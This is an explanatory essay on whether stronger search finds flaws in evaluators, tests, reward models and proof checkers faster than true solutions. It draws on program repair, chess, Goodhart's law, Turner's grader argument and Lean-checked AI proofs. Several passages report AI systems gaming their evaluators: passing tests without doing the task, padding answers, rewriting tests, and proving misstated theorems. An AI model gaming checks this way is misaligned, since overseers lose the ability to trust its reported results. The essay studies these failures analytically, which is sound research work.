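# Does stronger search find an evaluator's flaws faster than it finds true solutions?

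## What a search can find when its evaluator has errors

Many computer programs solve problems by search. They generate candidate solutions, score them and keep those that score highest. Chess programs choose moves this way, and automated planners choose sequences of actions. A language model can answer a hard question by writing many answers and submitting the one that scores best. The score rarely measures exactly what the user wants. It comes from a simulator, a set of tests, a formula or a trained model, and all of these have errors. A longer or cleverer search can therefore find either better solutions or candidates that merely score well.

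In program repair, for example, software tries edits to a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. GenProg does this by evolution, copying and mutating the programs that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list contains no numbers out of order, so the program passed every test without sorting anything.

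A search is any procedure that generates candidates and keeps those that an evaluator, in this case the tests, scores highly. A verifier is an evaluator that checks whether a finished answer is correct, as tests do. The proxy score is the score the evaluator gives a candidate, and the true value is how good the candidate really is. A true solution achieves the real goal, whatever its proxy score. An evaluator flaw is an error that makes a bad candidate score at least as well as a good one.

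Reward hacking is when a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its evaluator instead of doing the task. Such flaws also let ordinary mistakes through. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers use to compare coding agents. One problem required the program to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. In total, the 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five.

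### The same role in other fields

In chess, the true value of a position is whether White wins, draws or loses with perfect play. Nobody can compute it by brute force, since a full search from the opening would cover some 10^120 variations. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) therefore proposed an approximate scoring function that counts the pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn) and adjusts for pawn structure and mobility. Shannon noted that this function fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen, the function puts White nine points ahead, although Black will take a queen back on the next move. Later functions have more terms, such as those for threats and passed pawns in the hand-written code from the chess program Stockfish reproduced in Cafiero's *Chess* (2026), but they are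 still approximations.

A robot simulator scores a way of moving by computing what would happen, and its flaws lie where its physics differs from real physics. Karl Sims encountered such a flaw when he evolved simulated swimming creatures in the 1990s. His simulator used a simple method for advancing time in steps, which accumulated numerical errors during fast movements. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, using energy from these errors to move through the water at high speed.

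An automated planner works from a domain model, which lists the available actions, the conditions each requires and the effects each has. A plan passes the model's check if its actions, taken in order, lead to the goal. If the model lists a locked door as open, a plan that goes through the door passes the check but fails in the actual building. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, makes the more general point that formal rules can give strong guarantees, but only where the rules, the estimate of the current state and the assumed physics all match the task.

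A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models, AI judges and automatic checkers all compress many qualities of a response into a score. This compression gives some very different responses the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one can score equally, and a search guided only by the score then has no basis for selecting the valid one.

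### Four ways to make a search stronger

Search strength means how hard a search optimises, and researchers increase it in ways that need not have the same effect.

A search can draw more samples from an unchanged source. In best-of-N, a system draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N is a true solution. If each draw succeeds independently with probability p, coverage equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows for any p above zero. With p at 1 per cent, coverage reaches 63 per cent after 100 draws and 99 per cent after about 460. Even when the candidates include a true solution, selecting it requires information about quality that sampling does not supply, which is why *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats sampling and that information as separate resources.

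Deeper lookahead changes which positions the evaluator scores. A chess program that looks one move ahead applies Shannon's function to the positions after its own move. A program that looks further applies the function to the positions after the opponent's reply and chooses the move whose lowest resulting score is highest. In the queen exchange, the shallow program counts a gain of nine points, while the deeper one includes Black's recapture. The deeper program still uses the same function, but on later positions, where other exchanges may be under way.

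A search is more adaptive when it uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose later ones. Evolution works this way, and so does reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher scores. Each score carries some information about the evaluator, including its errors. If researchers fix k models in advance and test them all on one held-out data set of n examples, the largest error in the measured scores grows at most like √(log k / n). If they use earlier scores to choose each model, it can grow like √(k / n), as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains. For a thousand models and ten thousand examples, these come to about 0.03 and 0.3. The larger figure is a worst case. If it were typical, held-out tests would be much less useful than they are.

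Adaptive search looks less harmful in experiments with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model's score as the true value, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. Early on, reinforcement learning had a wider gap between proxy score and true value than best-of-N at the same proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak true value.

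Finally, the searcher can be more capable, proposing better candidates to begin with. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy score and true value in both. Wang and colleagues, however, describe an escalation as models improve, from padding answers to rewriting the tests. These accounts may be compatible, because the models in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment could only submit text to a fixed evaluator and had no test files or tools to tamper with.

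Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. It can be used to draw more samples, look further ahead or revise an answer more times. Reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, can do several of these within one answer, so a result about drawing more samples may not apply to them.

### Three readings of "faster"

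The claim that search finds flaws "faster" than solutions can also mean three things. It can mean that the search reaches a flaw before a true solution (first arrival), that the proportion of accepted candidates that are wrong rises as the search grows (false share), or that the true value of the chosen candidate falls as the search grows stronger (decline).

Suppose repair software tries random edits to a faulty sorting program. One edit in ten is a true repair, which passes the tests and earns 90 points. One in a hundred makes the program return an empty list, which also passes the tests and earns 100 points because the score includes a bonus for speed. All other edits fail and earn less than 50.

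A programmer who stops at the first edit to pass will have a true repair ten times out of eleven, so the search usually finds a solution before it finds a flaw in the evaluator. If the programmer instead collects every passing edit, about 9 per cent of them will be false, whether the search runs for ten draws or ten thousand. Best-of-N behaves differently from both of these searches.

| Edits drawn | Coverage | Expected false share of passing edits | Chance that the top scorer is a true repair |
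|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 9% | 59% |
| 23 | 91% | 9% | 73% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9% | 37% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 9% | 5% |

The top scorer is increasingly likely to be a true repair up to 23 draws and less likely after that, because the search eventually draws an empty-list program that beats every true repair. If that program scored 80 points instead of 100, first arrival and the false share would stay the same, but the decline would vanish and the last column would equal coverage. The decline depends on whether flaws outscore solutions, while first arrival depends on how common each is and on the order in which the search tries candidates.

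The order in which a search tries candidates can strongly affect whether it finds a correct solution before a wrong one that passes. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, studied two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects. In most of the programs, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by at least hundreds to one. The systems' standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects, and the first patch to pass was still correct for 11 of these with SPR and 15 with Prophet. Both systems try the more plausible edits first, SPR using hand-written rules and Prophet using patterns learned from human repairs. When Long and Rinard widened the range of edits, the search space contained correct patches for more defects, but the systems often found fewer of them, because testing the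 extra candidates took time and more wrong patches passed before the correct one was tried.

The false share differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that a verifier accepts. In the sorting example, the tests accept one wrong edit in ninety, a false positive rate of about 1 per cent, but the false share is 9 per cent because true repairs are uncommon. Drawing more candidates on one problem doesn't change the false share. A larger budget can still raise it across many problems, because it brings in harder ones, on which true solutions are rare and an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by the number of attempts a language model needed before a verifier accepted an answer, and had human experts check a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28 per cent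 false for problems that took two attempts, 35 per cent for three or four and 49 per cent for five to eight. An AI judge's figure for the last group was 24 per cent, so an automatic audit would have missed about half of the false answers.

Overoptimisation means searching past the point where true value stops rising with the proxy score and begins to fall. Gao and colleagues observed it with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Inflated proxy scores alone don't show overoptimisation, because true value may still be rising. For example, a weaker search might find a candidate that scores 60 and is worth 55, while a stronger search finds one that scores 100 and is worth 70. The gap between score and value grows from 5 to 30, but the user is still better off with the stronger search.

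### Why errors in a candidate's favour matter more

A verifier can accept a wrong candidate (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). What counts as wrong depends on the goal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if a user wants valid reasoning as well as the right number, accepting a correct answer that rests on faulty steps is also a false positive.

False negatives and false positives affect a search very differently. If a test suite wrongly rejects half of all true solutions at random, the search needs twice as many draws on average to get one accepted, so more search can make up for these errors. But if a wrong candidate passes, the search returns it to the user, and drawing more candidates from the same source and running the same tests doesn't prevent this. False negatives do lasting harm only when they are systematic, for instance when a test requires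 the exact error message from the developer's own fix and so rejects every other correct repair.

With graded scores, the same asymmetry appears even if the evaluator overrates candidates no more often than it underrates them. If all the candidates are equally good, their scores differ only by error, so the winner is the one with the largest error, as Arbuzov (2026) observes in *Decision System Engineering*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the winner among ten such candidates is overrated on average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error, and the winner among a thousand by about 3.2. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It puts a rare true solution at a disadvantage. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) considers one correct candidate among many wrong ones. The best-scoring wrong candidate has the most favorable of many errors,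 which the paper calls a "free bonus", while the correct candidate has only one.

An evaluator's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work under search. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models were trained against a verifier that accepted wrong numerical answers within a margin on either side of the correct one. Removing the margin on one side at first reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, but the models came out of training worse than before, and the verifier ended up accepting nearly all of their wrong answers. The one-sided margin seems to have steadily pushed the models towards estimates that were too high or too low.

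When an evaluator overrates some candidates, any search can exploit those errors, but the errors alone do not determine how much it will do so or how soon. One view is that strong search finds the flaws first. Another is that it mostly finds true solutions. A third is that the outcome depends on how scores are distributed among good and bad candidates.

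## The case that strong search finds the flaws first

The simplest argument that strong search finds an evaluator's flaws first comes from the optimizer's curse, which makes the winner of a search look better than it is. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decisions where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest.

Their example has three options, each worth zero, and estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average. With a hundred such options, the average disappointment is about 2.5, and it keeps growing roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. If a program generates the options, a stronger search therefore tends to return a candidate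 with a larger error in its score.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. In *Categorizing variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens and argue that the size of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

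Regressional Goodhart is a general form of the optimizer's curse. The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but the team will have turned away some better players. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this form of Goodhart is the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics shows how far to discount a high score.

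In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model may learn to score long answers highly because informative answers tend to be long. A search against that model then finds longer answers that are no more informative.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes candidates outside the range in which the proxy was correlated with the goal. Karl Sims's evolved swimming creatures are an example, since his simulator was reasonably accurate for slow movements and evolution favoured very fast ones. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the system becomes stronger. Tests on ordinary candidates therefore give little warning. Wang and colleagues describe the same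 process in language models, where strong optimisation produces kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features come to dominate the score.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent knows the proxy and tries to raise it for its own ends. According to *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, such an agent can use the other forms of Goodhart to do this, for example by creating extreme cases. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models were capable of it.

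Any search with a noisy evaluator will show the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The extremal and adversarial forms support the view more strongly, because they can make a strong search return a worse candidate than a weak search would.

### Turner's argument about plans

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner and his co-author Garrett Baker argued that some AI designs unavoidably search for plans that exploit an evaluator's flaws. In these designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose developers want diamonds, and train the actor to propose plans that the grader predicts will produce many diamonds. If the training works perfectly, the actor aims for high grades. A plan that wrongly gets a high grade serves that aim just as well as one that produces diamonds, so the actor is "positively searching for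 adversarial inputs which fool the grader".

The argument also depends on the size of the search. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and Turner thinks some plan can probably trick any simple grading procedure. A plan that tricks the grader may be able to get a higher grade than any plan that earns its grade by making diamonds. If so, a search through all plans for the highest grade will select one that tricks the grader.

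Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about whether she would judge him to be working hard. While he is young, he works hard. Later he spends more time near his gym teacher, because he notices that his mother has a crush on the teacher and rates him more highly when he does. When he becomes far cleverer than she is, he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head would make her rate him 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. In the other version, she makes him care about hard work itself, so he has no reason to look for the scribbles.

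Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. The analyst starts with a prior expectation of how good the options are and distrusts very high estimates. Turner objects that the prior and the assumed size of the errors can be wrong, and that a search over a very wide space would find those mistakes too.

A follow-up essay, *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, gave a probability of about 95 per cent that nobody will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner expects the problem to be mild when the set of possible actions is very small, and a grader that accepts only a few plans written in advance can't be exploited at all. The danger arises when the search has to find plans that people could not have specified themselves. The claim also doesn't cover a person who thinks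 of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun, because that person isn't trying to maximise the rating.

### Replies to Turner

Turner advised building agents that consider fewer plans and avoid those likely to fool them. Wei Dai, who also writes on AI alignment, asked whether such an agent wouldn't still be maximising over the plans that remained. He pointed out that people consider only a few plans at a time and still fall for scams and join cults. He added that charitable funders read many proposals, some possibly written to mislead, and respond by making their evaluation harder to fool rather than concluding that grant-making is doomed. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed. But he replied that funders face adversaries that already exist, whereas a designer can choose not to build one.

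Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the actor in question can't exploit its remaining errors. He also doubted that giving an agent the right goal directly would avoid the problem. If trainers mistakenly reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds, it may come to pursue pictures instead of diamonds, and a strong search will then find excellent ways to make them. Shah's point about robustness matters more here because it replaces a claim about all graders with a comparison between a particular grader and a particular search, which experiments can test.

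Other participants distinguished between sampling plans and searching for the highest-scoring one. One imagined using the language model GPT-3 to write an essay praising a company. Sampling an essay should give reasonable text, but searching for the highest-scoring text would tend to give the word "good" over and over. A system that samples a few plausible plans and picks the best is therefore much less exposed to the evaluator's flaws than one that searches every possible plan. Shah accepted that plans similar to ones already tried would be safer for a while, but expected people to want very novel plans eventually, which would bring the original problem back.

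One commenter argued that choosing the single highest score under uncertainty just selects noise, so capable planners will spread their choices over several high-scoring options. This helps if the top scores are close together. But if a flaw gives one option a far higher score than the rest, as in the blackboard example, a rule that favours higher scores will still choose it nearly every time.

### The counting argument

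Another argument for the view is that wrong solutions that score well far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a program must answer yes or no to each of 20 possible inputs, and a test suite checks ten of them. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to answer the other ten, so 1,024 behaviours pass the tests, but only one of them is correct. With 40 possible inputs and the same ten tests, more than a billion behaviours pass. A search that tried behaviours at random would almost certainly find an incorrect one that passes before it found the correct one.

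Real searches, however, favour some candidates over others. If a programmer gets each untested input right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a program that passes in the 20-input case is correct on all 10 untested inputs with probability 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy per input, the probability rises to 90 per cent, although the number of wrong behaviours that pass is the same. On real software, Long and Rinard's repair systems likewise often found a correct patch first, although far more wrong patches than correct ones passed.

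Good candidates can also outnumber bad ones. In the discussion of the GPT-3 example, a participant noted that the number of natural ways to continue a text grows roughly exponentially with its length, while there are far fewer repetitive ones. The repetitive texts are still a danger because they may score highest.

Wang and colleagues argue more from effort than from numbers. They say optimisation pushes a model into the evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less computation there. This is plausible for the faulty sorting program, since returning an empty list takes less code than sorting. But for a capable programmer who already knows how to sort, returning an empty list takes only slightly less effort, and finding out which wrong programs the tests accept may take more work than writing the right one.

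### Overestimates and worse choices

The optimizer's curse shows that the winner's score is too high, but not that the winner is a bad choice. When every option is worth zero, the analyst loses nothing whichever one they choose, but in most searches the candidates differ in value.

Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of the highest-scoring candidate's score then comes from its true value and half from error.

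| Candidates drawn | Average score of the winner | Its average true value | Average true value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The evaluator overestimates the highest-scoring of 100 candidates by about 1.8, but that candidate's true value is also about 1.8 higher than a random pick's. Moving from 100 candidates to 1,000 increases both the overestimate and the true value. More search still helps even when the evaluator is very poor. If its errors are three times as large, with a standard deviation of 3, the true value of the highest-scoring candidate is about 0.8 with 100 candidates and about 1.0 with 1,000.

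A table in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper also shows, for three options, that expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, so the choice between them doesn't matter. In that case it is 0.85, and the analyst picks each option a third of the time. When the options' true values are one standard deviation of error apart, it falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

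In the normal example, a Bayesian analyst would halve every score. This removes the overestimate on average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search returns the same candidate. Similarly, Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an evaluator that adds a constant to every score is wrong about every candidate but still ranks them perfectly.

### The premises the view still needs

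This view becomes much stronger if a few candidates have far larger errors than the rest. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is unfamiliar to the evaluator and has an error with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is then usually familiar, and its average true value is about 1.6. The highest-scoring of 100,000 is almost always unfamiliar, and its average true value is only about 1.0. Extremal Goodhart is a reason to expect such errors, because evaluators tend to be least accurate on unusual candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from these errors depends on how often very large ones occur.

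The other possible premise is that the search steers towards errors. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as in a single draw. If a language model produces some exploit once in a billion answers, best-of-100 returns it at most once in ten million. A search that learns from the evaluator's scores has no such limit, because each partial success can lead it closer to the exploit. A planner with a long horizon can also fit its plan to the errors in its model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a model that helps train or oversee it if training rewards the system based on that model's output, and that the likelihood also depends on the system's abilities and computing resources.

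A search can exploit an evaluator's flaw without understanding it. Wahi describes a system that repeatedly revised a prompt and kept the revisions that an AI judge scored well. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of outputs that passed the judge's reasoning check rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The search had exploited a flaw in the judge without making the results better or worse by that measure.

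## The case that strong search mostly finds true solutions

The opposing view is that a strong search usually finds true solutions, because it can often replace the evaluator's estimates with facts. Suppose a chess program is considering a queen sacrifice. Shannon's piece-counting function counts this as a loss of nine points. But if the program searches a few moves further and finds that every reply leads to checkmate, the sacrifice wins under the rules of chess, whatever the function's score.

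Other searches can also replace estimates with facts. Repair software can run an edited program instead of predicting what it will do, and a mathematician who completes a proof no longer has to judge which approach looks promising. In noughts and crosses, a computer can play out every possible game, so it doesn't need a scoring function.

Proven outcomes protect a search best when they carry the highest possible score. If a chess program ranks a forced checkmate above anything its scoring function can award, it will never pass up a checkmate it has found for a position the function overrates. A certain draw gives less protection, because if the function wrongly rates another position as slightly better than a draw, the program will choose the move that leads there and may lose.

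A fact can also answer a narrower question than the user had in mind. For example, GenProg's empty-list program did pass its tests, but that didn't show whether it could sort.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding a factor of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 attempts, ending at 89, while checking that 89 and 97 are its factors takes one multiplication. P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, is whether a computer could quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most researchers expect that it could not.

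Turner doubts that anyone will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor. But multiplying numbers takes far less ingenuity than factoring them, and it still exposes every false factorisation. This example answers Turner's doubt only for problems with such checks, which are scarce for the real-world plans he was writing about.

For some problems without an exact check, checking an answer still takes less work than finding one. Zeng, He and colleagues measured this difference for AI agents that research questions on the web, in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025). One question asked for a 1992 video game and gave clues about other games in the series. Finding the game could take a long search, but checking a suggested title meant looking up only a few facts. On a set of such questions, the language model GLM-4.5 used about 75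 tool calls on average to find an answer and 18 to check one. On an easier set, it used about 17 and 11.

Checking was also a better use of extra computation than making more attempts. When GLM-4.5 made eight attempts at each question, its most common answer was right 36 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and raised accuracy to 41 per cent. Having the model check the original eight answers took about 100 more calls and raised accuracy to 45 per cent. The checker was the same model with different instructions, so it could still make mistakes.

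Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Zeng and colleagues note that a programmer may find it fairly easy to write code but very hard to show that it has no security holes.

### Coverage without selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tests how much repeated sampling alone can improve the performance of language models that are now long outdated. It reports coverage on several kinds of problem.

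| Model | Problems | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Real software problems | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

For most models and tasks, coverage c after k samples roughly followed c = exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative constants. Coverage approaches 1 much more slowly on a set of problems than on a single problem, because the set includes hard ones that the model solves only once in thousands of attempts. However, none of the Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

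The gains largely disappeared when the researchers had no exact way to select the right answer. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems for which it produced at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. The researchers tried selecting the most common answer, selecting the one a reward model scored highest, and combining the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems for which it selected a correct answer from 40.5 to only 41.4 per cent.

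Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain mathematically how exact and imperfect selectors differ. As the number of samples grows, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with an exact selector, but can shrink far more slowly, or even grow, with an imperfect one.

The coverage figures depend on imperfect checks. For the software problems, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any patch passed its tests. Stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the passing patches in the later study of SWE-bench Verified, so some of the 56 per cent of problems counted as solved probably were not. In mathematics, a correct final number counted as a solution, so Pythia-160M's 57 per cent may include lucky guesses. However, the researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct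 to school-level problems and judged over 90 per cent of it valid. The programming tests also erred in the other direction, since for 35 of 122 problems they rejected solutions that the data set listed as correct.

### Strong search meets a proof checker

Mathematics offers a more exact check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a formal proof, a computer has checked every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms. Wrong proofs vastly outnumber correct ones, but the counting argument has little force here if the kernel rejects every wrong one.

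In 2026, AI systems became strong enough to use this check on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

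OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge. OpenAI withdrew less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, but nobody could have read them all carefully in a day.

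The following month, proofs appeared of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many steps it takes to calculate polynomials. It concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. They are identical except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications can calculate permanents comparably fast. For more than forty years, nobody could prove that the permanent of an m-by-m grid needs more than about m² log m steps.

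On 23 November Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude of the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published another less than four hours later. Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts OpenAI's Lean code at 440,000 lines. The proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). Lean's kernel could check both, since checking a proof doesn't require understanding why the conjecture is true.

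Much of the search strength behind such results seems to come from more capable models rather than huge numbers of samples. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find an earlier set of ten results would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Lean could also help during the search. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to write formal proofs as they work and use Lean to discard faulty reasoning.

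### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of a definition. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's creator describes the case in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

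*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it. Breitner, who supervised Claude's work, describes this in *Riemann con leche* (2026) and says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. If he is right, these systems found true proofs even though the kernel had flaws they might have exploited.

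### Proofs of the wrong statement

The main objection to this evidence is that an exact checker also accepts a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it means something else. Lean's kernel would still accept a correct proof of that statement, because it doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its meaning.

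Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. A straightforward way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A system that tried to prove it would fail, but one that could either prove or disprove it would succeed at once, though the disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

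In about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, or 13 per cent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena suggests that some of the formalisation was unfinished, so these cases are poor evidence that the model searched for easier statements. But anyone who took the Lean code as proof of the main theorem would have been misled. The true mismatch rate may be higher, since Avigad and colleagues report that many of the written results differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways.

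A mismatch between a written proof and a Lean proof is less serious than a mismatch between the theorems they prove. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time has a written version and a Lean version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two do not correspond, so the Lean check does not show that the written proof is correct. However, if the Lean theorem has the intended meaning, the Lean proof establishes the result even if the written proof contains errors. Avigad and colleagues see little remaining doubt that the result is correct.

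Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains expert-checked statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, but it lacks many of the definitions that other problems need. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena describes a formal proof as the best evidence that this statement is right. This is plausible because the theorem lists every group of a certain kind, so an error in the list would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

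Stronger search can reduce the proportion of successes that come from misstated problems. Suppose a team formalises 1,000 open problems and accidentally misstates 50 of them in ways that make them easy. A weak system that solves those 50 and 2 per cent of the others will report 69 successes, of which 72 per cent are false. A stronger system that solves those 50 and 40 per cent of the others will report 430, of which 12 per cent are false. The proportion falls because the misstated problems are solved first and their number is fixed, so the extra successes from stronger search are true solutions.

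### How rare false acceptances must be

Strong search mostly finds true solutions when, at the difficulty being searched, true solutions are more common than wrong candidates that the checker accepts. If a fraction p of candidates are true solutions and the checker accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, the search finds p true solutions for every f(1 − p) false ones. The table gives the resulting share of accepted candidates that are false.

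| True solutions among candidates | Checker accepts 1 wrong candidate in 100 | Checker accepts 1 in 100,000 | Checker accepts 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 91% | 1% |

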